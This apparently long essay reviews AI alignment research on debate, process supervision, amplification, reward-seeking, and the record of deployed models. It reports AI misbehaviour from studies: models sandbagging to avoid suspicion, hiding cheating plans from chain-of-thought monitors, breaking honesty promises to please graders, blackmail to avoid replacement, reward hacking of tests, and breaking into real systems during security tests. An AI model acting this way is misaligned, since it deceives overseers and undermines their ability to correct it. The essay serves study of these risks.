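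In three of the five pairs of critic and judge, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from an answer, one independent critique and a verdict, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

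Critique models might provide most of the benefit of debate without the contest, depending on whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported evidence for this possibility in 2026, in work that Kenton and colleagues cite as Gould et al. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The group then imitated training the solver by selecting the solutions that did best with the judge, and imitated training the critic by selecting the most damaging critiques.

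Selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy in some settings, because it favored convincing but wrong answers. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the problem, and selecting the best critiques then added almost nothing. Replies to the critic improved accuracy on programming and logic but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting the best replies also made little difference.

Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite in training. In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver in training has many thousands of attempts to find what a fixed critic misses, while selection can only pick from solutions the model would already have written. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may start to matter once the solver has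 learned to exploit an untrained one. Its debaters also worked without hidden reasoning, and it says its results don't settle whether training the critic is useful. The result from Kenton and colleagues is more relevant to training, although they describe it only briefly.

### Flaws that nobody can find

All these tasks have answers that a program can check, and a capable critic can often find the error. The second step of debate's argument fails if neither debater can find the error. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob may be sure the conclusion is false, but if he has to challenge one step and picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because then Bob could also defeat true claims that need long arguments. Elizabeth Barnes,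 Paul Christiano and colleagues described this *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answered it in 2025 with *prover–estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob could give every step a 99.9% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Alice can't exploit his estimates because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

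This works only if true claims have arguments that still hold when such estimates change slightly, and some true claims may have no such argument. The theory also assumes that debaters can find nearly the best reply to each other and that training gives them the intended incentives. Kenton and colleagues' experience with long critiques suggests that the last assumption could easily fail, though they tested a different game.

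### Honest debaters with other aims

Debate could also work as intended and still leave the judge open to influence on other matters. In a debate about whether a bridge design is safe, several true arguments may each be enough to win. A debater who wanted to harm one supplier could choose the arguments that mention that supplier's past failures. The judge would then reach the right verdict on the bridge but also think less of the supplier.

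Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, work out a mathematical version of this problem. They use one of the 2023 protocols, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a long calculation. Bob can stop her and dispute a report, and the judge checks only the disputed one. The check has to tolerate small errors, so Alice can shift each probability slightly without losing. Each shift reveals very little about some unrelated matter, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

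As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This limits shading but gives the judge more work. They show that debate's guarantees don't cover this behavior, but because they ran no experiments with language models, they don't show that AI systems would engage in it.

Michael objects more broadly to the idea that a truthful AI would be aligned. What a person asks for may differ from what they want, and an overseer who sees only the request can't reward the AI for doing what the person wanted instead. Debate might establish whether the AI did what it was asked to do, but a person who worded the request badly would still not get what they wanted.

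### How far the evidence reaches

CriticGPT's success is strong evidence that RLHF can train a model to find bugs that experienced contractors miss. It also gives some support to recursive reward modeling, which needs trained helpers that make human evaluation more accurate. But it is little evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is debate's premise. A competent programmer can recognize a bug more easily once someone has pointed to it, and that much weaker premise is enough to explain the success. It would hold even if AI systems could defend lies about code that no programmer understands, so CriticGPT would probably have done about as well whether or not debate's premise is true.

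The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is better evidence because it could easily have gone badly. A critic trained to win might have confused the judge and made the solver worse, and the early versions without word limits showed how. The solver's accuracy held up, which is moderate evidence that an equally capable rival can protect a weaker judge, at least in mathematics. The experiment is also evidence against the more hopeful view that competition will make debaters honest without careful design of the game.

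Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on debate, developers measure whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers can do this for math and code. For work that nobody can grade, they would have to assume that the results carry over from tasks with known answers.

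## Reasoning training

Debate and critique models help an overseer judge an answer. Process supervision has the overseer judge how the model got there.

Process supervision and amplification seemed safe because an overseer would understand the work, but reasoning models mostly learn without such an overseer. These models still look like a success for process supervision because they write down their steps and are far better at hard problems than models that answer at once. They also resemble amplification because they break problems into smaller pieces and learn from the results.

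### Rewarding each step

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of process supervision, compared two kinds of reward model for mathematics. One learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right, which a program could check. The other learned from people who marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The researchers collected about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because labels on those would improve it most.

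The step-level reward model estimated the probability $p_i$ that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

Five steps at 95% each give a score of about 0.77. If one of the five drops to 20%, the score falls to about 0.16.

A model built from GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The step-level model's picks had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It beat both the answer-only reward model and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On more than 200 questions from recent science and math exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-only model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

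The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of feedback varied. Having people label everything again would have cost too much, so they used the large step-level model to label the solutions. Step feedback still produced better results. They think this is because it shows where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking an attempt only as wrong gives little information.

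They also argued that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it encourages reasoning that people can follow and directly rewards good reasoning, instead of treating a good outcome as a sign of it. They warned that, at worst, a model rewarded for outcomes could learn to exploit the reward signal and become misaligned. Anthropic argued more broadly the same year that a model learning by trial and error may pick up deception or a habit of acquiring resources because these help it succeed, whereas an overseer who judges each step can penalize them.

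Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, since the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) suggested the method might offer "the best of both worlds", but added that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside math.

The experiment measured only the performance half of that claim. The reward models ranked finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately left out the next stage, in which a reward model would train the model that writes them. The study therefore couldn't show whether a model rewarded for its steps while learning to solve problems would reason honestly. OpenAI's announcement obscures this omission by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

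School mathematics is also a poor place to look for dishonest reasoning, because a good step is a correct one and the labelers could check it. The safety argument is about models that might have something to hide and overseers who might miss it, and neither was present.

### What reasoning models learn from

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of how to train a reasoning model. It begins with R1-Zero, an experimental version made from a model that had only learned to predict text. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the designated places. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. The company suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model, so it left the model free to find its own.

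R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. No overseer had rewarded these habits, although the model could draw on a good deal of worked mathematics in the text it had learned from.

The DeepSeek researchers list process supervision among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since models may judge this badly and people can't label enough steps. And a model in training learns to exploit any model that judges its steps, while retraining the judge takes more compute and complicates the process.

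The DeepSeek team adds that a step-level reward model is good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used it in their experiment. The two results are therefore compatible, since a reward model can be reliable when choosing among solutions that weren't optimized to score well on it, but unreliable once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what it rewards. The team also cautions that its own failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

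*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives examples of this kind of exploitation. In one experiment, the model in training learned to produce empty or nonsensical responses that the step-level reward model rated highly. With a different reward model, it wrote a single step and stopped. With a third, trained on OpenAI's released solutions with new labels, the trivial answers disappeared, but the model began to put its entire solution into one long step. When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, as it was in 2023, a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose points.

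The released version of R1 did receive some reward for its reasoning, though not for getting each step right. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A reward model for harmlessness also scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The reward model for helpfulness assessed only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

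R1's success is therefore hardly evidence for the 2023 safety argument, which relied on people endorsing the reasoning steps. If anything, it counts against the claim of a negative alignment tax. Step-level rewards had looked better than answer-only rewards for choosing solutions, but DeepSeek found them not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. Even the modest reward for readable language lowered performance slightly.

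### Why many researchers now leave the reasoning alone

By 2025, many safety researchers were advising developers not to reward or punish the chain of thought at all. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model punished for writing down a plan to cheat can learn to leave out the plan and still cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should consider how their training decisions affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, because that ability may be fragile.

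The advice is close to the opposite of the 2023 proposal because the proposal assumed, with little discussion, that the written steps are the process that produces the answer. If they are only a partial record of what the network computes, rewarding them improves the record but may leave the process unchanged.

This doesn't quite refute process supervision. The cheating model was rewarded for the outcome, which made cheating worthwhile, and penalized for its reasoning, which made the cheating worth hiding. A model rewarded only for its steps would have less reason to hide a shortcut, because the shortcut would bring no reward. Some safety researchers still favor rewarding only the steps for long tasks whose results are hard to grade. Some people at OpenAI didn't change sides either. They had preferred outcome-based training from early on because it keeps pressure off the chain of thought.

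How much a model's reasoning reveals in 2026 depends on the model and the situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews what is known about reasoning in which a model thinks about the *grader*, the automated process that scores its output. Some of this reasoning is candid. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that got hold of the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

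A model may be aware of a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. Altering the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

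Højmark and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training, on tasks designed to bring out this behavior. The written reasoning discussed graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts, but the final action was aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of the transcripts, a reader of the reasoning would have had no explicit warning. The researchers conclude that written reasoning is neither a robust nor a comprehensive way to measure the behavior.

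People can accept all of this and still consider readable reasoning a safety gain, whatever its origin. In 2018, many safety researchers expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning agents like those that play video games, whose decisions nobody could follow. Today's most capable models do much of their work in human language. Developers adopted long chains of thought because they raised scores, but a monitor can still use them. Without the written reasoning, the Mythos model's slightly flawed solution might have looked like an honest attempt.

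This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the 2023 one. But it can't support the 2023 argument, because the reasoning is informative largely to the extent that developers have *not* rewarded it for looking good. Outcome-based training doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages suggests. The gain could shrink if developers start training the chain of thought to look good, or if they switch to models that do more of their reasoning without words.

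### The amplification argument

Amplification is meant to run for many rounds. If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, then

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

*Amplify* means having the person and several copies of the model answer questions as a team. *Distill* means training a new model to give the team's answers directly. The plan is called iterated distillation and amplification after these two steps. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* reused the name for a later form of training.

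The safety argument is an induction with three premises:

1. The first model can be trusted. It is weak, and it learns from a person.
2. Amplification preserves trust. If the copies can be trusted, so can a person working with them, and the team is more capable than any one copy.
3. Distillation preserves trust, because the team overseeing the new model is more capable than the new model is.

If all three hold, every model in the series can be trusted, however capable it becomes. Distillation looks like the most dangerous part, since a model in training might learn to give answers that only seem right. The plan addresses this by keeping the overseer more capable than the model being trained. A person with a hundred copies of this month's model would oversee the training of next month's model, which should be only somewhat better than a single copy of this month's.

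The premises have to hold almost perfectly, because errors build up. If each round had an independent 1% chance of producing a model that can't be trusted, and no later round repaired the damage, the chance of getting through 50 rounds safely would be about 61%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the plan's main critics, disputed the idea that trustworthy parts add up to a trustworthy whole. On this view, the plan leaves the difficulty hidden in how the parts interact. For example, ten thousand honest, harmless clerks could each do one small sum and pass the result to the next desk. If those sums together make up the calculations of an AI that nobody trusts, the office will produce whatever that AI would have produced.

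A defender could reply that the person decides how to split up the question and can refuse to hand out sums whose purpose nobody understands. That might well keep the team safe, but it might also prevent the team from solving the hardest problems, if those require thinking that doesn't divide into pieces a person can follow. The second premise needs a way of dividing the work that is both safe and powerful, and the toy problems in the 2018 amplification paper couldn't show that one exists.

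### Loops without the person

Some researchers have suggested that language models that improve by training on their own better answers are a test of amplification. AlphaZero is analogous, with its search acting as amplification and its network's training as distillation. Such a test could establish that a loop of this kind can add a great deal of capability, as it did for AlphaZero, which started from random play and came to play far better than any person.

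But AlphaZero also had the rules of the game. If its search had a blind spot, it would tend to lose games, and the losses would help correct the fault. In amplification, the person's judgment is the standard of success, so nothing outside the loop would reveal that the judgment had drifted.

| | Amplification | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A weak model that learns from a person | Random play | A model that predicts text |
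| How answers improve | A person divides the question among copies of the model | A search looks ahead | The model reasons at length and makes many attempts |
| What decides which answers are good | The person, helped by the copies | The rules of the game | A program that checks answers; reward models for general requests |
| Human imitation | In every round | None | Text prediction and some example answers |

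DeepSeek's training included a loop of this general kind. After a round of reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model produce answers, selected good ones, trained on them and then returned to reinforcement learning. They also trained smaller models on 800,000 examples to imitate R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size trained directly by large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

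These results support two of amplification's practical assumptions. By working in many small steps, a model can solve problems that it couldn't solve at once, and another model can learn the resulting ability by imitation. By the standard of selective confirmation, the results don't support the rest of amplification, because it played no part in the success.

The first element to disappear was human control over the reasoning. R1-Zero generated its own steps, and reinforcement learning strengthened whichever ones led to correct answers. R1 started from several thousand examples of readable, humanlike reasoning, which gave it an initial style but didn't put a person in charge of how it solved later problems.

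R1's training also lacks a trusted overseer. The program that checks R1's mathematics has the correct answer, which gives it an advantage over any trainee on that one point, but it cannot evaluate the reasoning. It would give full marks to a correct answer reached by a method that nobody would approve. Amplification made the much stronger demand that the overseer be able to understand the trainee's work.

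For open-ended requests, R1 was trained with reward models. The one for helpfulness was trained on the judgments of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built from the same base as R1. The researchers used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking. That risk fits the third premise, which requires an overseer more capable than the trainee, but it is weak support because a reward model can have exploitable errors even if it was trained on the judgments of a very capable model.

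DeepSeek also tried a search modeled on AlphaZero's but dropped it. A model writing text has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, and the researchers found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers. R1's success is also weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's objection, because the objection is about work where no program can check the final answer. Where a program can check it, the check can catch a bad interaction between the steps even if nobody understands the interaction.

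### Models that side with the grader

The third premise can fail without anyone noticing. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI call the second disposition *reward-seeking*. They found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

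Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model could keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

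The models came from an early and a late point in a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for their main comparisons the researchers use log-odds. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the gap is

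$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

This comes to about 0.7 for the early model and 4.2 for the late one. The belief that the grader rewards finishing therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early model and nearly 70 for the late one.

The late model had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% figure is more revealing. The model became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders as caring more about finishing. Anyone who saw only that result would have thought the model was very honest.

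The researchers had to set the two authorities against each other because a model can otherwise assume that they agree. In a preliminary experiment, they used a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders and taught it that European law favors a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. To check the final method, they trained three models, each to please a different known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please.

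The experiments also covered harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. Training a separate open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

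These were unfinished models without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. All the tests involved coding. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early model more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Still, an intent-following model should have moved in the opposite direction from the late model, so the results are fairly strong evidence that the late model was tracking its grader.

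The result bears out the warning from Lightman and colleagues that a model rewarded for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward signal. It gives less support to their remedy of marking the reasoning steps, because whoever marks the steps is also a grader, and a model that seeks approval for its answers could learn to seek approval for its reasoning. The result also shows how a round of training could break the chain of trust in amplification. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns full reward, so training can't penalize the disposition. An overseer who understood the trainee better might notice it, as amplification is designed to allow, but o3's training didn't test that.

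### Why a trait can spread without being the target

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to accompany high reward, whether or not the designers had it in mind. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

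Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is the weight that training gives the attempt, and a bar means an average. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more weight.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, the others succeed 50% of the time, and the model learns only from successes. Of the 52 successes, 12 include thinking about the grader, so the share of attempts with this trait rises from 20% to about 23%. If the success rates stayed the same, ten rounds would bring it to about 61%, even though nobody rewarded thinking about the grader. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1.

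*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let developers address the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms. Experiments with several training setups and models supported the framework.

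*Physics of RL*, a toy model, suggests that variety in training tasks could favor reward-seeking, the habit of asking what the grader will check. This habit can help with almost any task, while a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting lists. On a single task, reward-seeking can win out over direct skill if it starts with an advantage or improves faster. With more kinds of task, each success also strengthens reward-seeking on other tasks, so even if it is very rare at first, it can take over if the training is varied enough. This requires that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that ordinary skill at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic carries over between tasks too, so variety should favor useful general skills as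 well as undesirable ones.

If variety does favor reward-seeking, that is a problem for developers, because more varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal. It works by including cases where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. There may be no such cases for a model whose goal is the reward itself.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 finding and did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its outcome-based training. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount, variety or how easily a model could exploit it. The Price equation is consistent with either result. If thinking about the grader earned Olmo no extra reward, the covariance would be about zero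 and selection would not have made the trait more common. A closer comparison would measure that covariance in both training runs, which would require access to o3's training records as well as Olmo's.

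## The record of deployed models

The strongest case for treating success as evidence of safety relies on the whole record of deployed models instead of on any single technique. Most widely used models give people what they want nearly all the time, though a reward-seeking model might do the same. A billion people use these models without disaster, and measured misbehavior fell during 2025 while developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

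### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 method and recursive reward modeling, gave an early version of this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while he was at OpenAI. He argued that game-playing agents, once the expected route to advanced AI, would have known almost nothing about human values, so someone would have had to teach them. Language models start out knowing a lot about human values, and training them to behave better turned out to be easy.

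Leike had also thought it reasonably likely that his own method, learning from human preferences, wouldn't really work. He would have been amazed if InstructGPT's training had been worth a fivefold increase in model size. Judged by raters' preferences, it was worth more than a hundredfold increase. The early critique models also helped reviewers more than he had expected.

Leike argues that if current systems had turned out much harder to align, we should have worried more about future ones, so the good results must be some reason to worry less. He is right, though the reason may be very weak.

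*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), written after Leike moved to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a harder test. Some theories of how AI goes wrong predict that large amounts of reinforcement learning will produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them. Early in 2025, the evidence seemed to support these theories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the tests that graded its code, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed a lot of deception, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo.

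Later models did better on Leike's preferred measure, the *automated audit*, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. The auditor might tell its target that a shutdown is imminent unless people come to harm. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, from May. Opus 4.5, from November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good. Anthropic also trained specifically against *agentic misalignment*, which includes the blackmail, and from Sonnet 4.5 onward the measured rate of such behavior was essentially zero.

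The 2025 trend should have surprised anyone who thought that more reinforcement learning would make models steadily more deceptive. It is therefore better evidence about safety than ChatGPT's popularity, which hardly any theory of misalignment ruled out.

*No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that several researchers have become more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Garriga-Alonso's essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, describes current AIs as really nice and somewhat naive, though he is "not fully convinced" of his thesis.

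In a forum discussion about RLHF, one participant estimated that the good generalization of models so far amounted to about one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2. Claude 3 Opus had acted as if it cared about human values in situations far from its training, and reasoning models hadn't begun to think in private codes, as some people had predicted in 2022 that they would.

The person who started the discussion had expected RLHF to seem to work for years before it failed, so they saw little reason to update. But they conceded that the results counted against some theories of misalignment that people held in 2022. One bit seems a sensible estimate of the update for people who held those theories, and the estimate should be lower for people who had always expected RLHF to fail later.

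### Human text and later repairs

The record supports the arguments for the ancestor designs only if the features those arguments relied on produced the good behavior. Much of that behavior seems to have come instead from training on human writing. According to Transformer, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Garriga-Alonso now thinks models understand them fairly innately because they learn from so much human writing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise writes that models inherit many humanlike motivations from this first stage of training.

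None of the earlier designs, including amplification and debate, depended on pretraining on human text. If that pretraining explains why current models are nice, that would be good news about safety and would support Leike's 2022 point about language models. It would provide little evidence for amplification or debate, because the models would have been nice without them.

Targeted repairs explain more of the trend. Leike's colleagues addressed agentic misalignment by creating examples for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model. The 2017 method deserves some credit because it supplied the reward model. But the engineers already knew what the fault looked like, whereas the 2018 designs were meant to catch faults that people can't see on their own.

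Leike concludes that simple interventions are very effective at making models behave better. He adds in a footnote that they would work just as well at making models behave worse, and that an evil version of Claude with the same abilities would be pretty easy to make. This is evidence that developers have a lot of control over today's models. It also means that a model's good behavior depends on whether its developers noticed what needed fixing.

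The best evidence for the 2018 designs is a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. He told Transformer that baseline scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. His surprise is informative because he could easily have been disappointed. Still, it is one expert's impression of basic methods, and he expects a lot to start breaking down once models are far more capable than people.

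Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organization, is less optimistic about the models themselves. Its *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes their misbehavior mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards the wrong things when a task is hard to check, and not to coherent hidden goals or intentional sabotage. It also reports that training a model's character hasn't solved the problem. If this is right, models behave worst on the tasks their overseers are least able to check. That supports the concern behind the 2018 designs, but it doesn't show that those designs would help.

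### Alignment on easy mode

In a 2022 essay, Leike wrote that people who can't win on easy mode shouldn't expect to win on hard mode, but that they might win on easy mode and still fail on hard mode. He used the same image in a January 2026 essay, writing that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

Leike uses "easy mode" to mean that people can read and understand what the models produce. Today's repairs depend on this, because researchers make them by writing training examples, reading transcripts and checking whether a change has helped. He thinks that once researchers can't follow what a model is doing, the work will feel like trying to raise a score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust.

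Anthropic has tried to prepare for that. Its scalable oversight researchers spent much of 2025 on hard *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear right answer, but Leike reports that they haven't made much progress. He doesn't know why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve. If so, the poor results are due to the choice of tasks and aren't strong evidence against the techniques, but they don't support the 2018 arguments either.

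Models have become much more capable since January. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But a program can check a formal proof. Leike's 2022 essay gave a theorem prover as an example of an AI that would be useful and pretty safe, because nobody would have to trust it. So even when a model surpasses every mathematician, its mathematical work can still be an easy case for alignment.

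Leike hopes that people will never have to face hard mode alone. He thinks they need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, which can then work on aligning its successors. People could check its work because they know the field. This plan depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. Part of Leike's evidence for that is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Committees spent perhaps 12 hours reviewing a paper that had taken more than 1,000 hours to write, and two committees agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

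That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the committees would still have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. The researchers who submitted the papers also weren't trying to sneak anything dangerous past the reviewers. Leike acknowledges that work by an adversary may be much harder to check. His example is training code that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling the random numbers, a trick that a reviewer would miss without already knowing about it.

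A commenter on the 2026 essay adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake and miss it when checking each other's work. The commenter also doubts that people could solve this by checking only the fuzzy parts of the research, because every part involves small judgments, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention.

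Leike himself requires more evidence than the simple argument from success offers. He wrote in 2022 that developers always have to show that a new system is aligned enough, rather than leaving others to show that something has changed since the last one. He also warned against relying on good generalization just because it seems to work well, since people who stop evaluating what a system does are "flying blind" and may not find out until far too late that it has stopped generalizing.

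### What a million good uses can show

Suppose people use a model a million times and nobody sees a serious failure. If each use has the same independent chance $p$ of failing, the chance of a clean record over $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

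With a million uses, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day.

The bound applies only to uses of the same kind. Suppose that in ten of the million uses, the model did work that nobody could have checked. Ten clean uses show only that the failure rate for such work is below about 26%, assuming someone would have noticed a failure. If people notice just one failure in a hundred, the bound for ordinary uses also rises, from 3 in a million to 300 in a million.

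Good uses of a model also may not be independent evidence of its safety. If the model were behaving well only until it could succeed at a treacherous turn, every earlier use would go well for that same reason, so a billion good uses would provide little more evidence about that danger than a thousand.

Safety engineers have rules for this kind of evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, allows a company to rely on a component's history if the component is "proven in use". The history has to come from the specific configuration the company plans to use, under the same or sufficiently similar conditions. If a pressure controller has worked for ten years in water plants, its record doesn't automatically carry over to a chemical plant, and a software change can put the record in doubt. The standard's guidance on statistical evidence also requires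 an adequate way to detect failures.

These conditions would be hard for AI models to meet, because developers replace models every few months, users keep finding new work for them, and some failures are hard to see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still includes experience with earlier models among its four reasons for thinking that the company's newest models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. That experience is reasonable evidence if models with similar training behave similarly. The report also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

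Two sets of incidents from 2026 show how much the conditions matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, and found no other case as serious, which works out to about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

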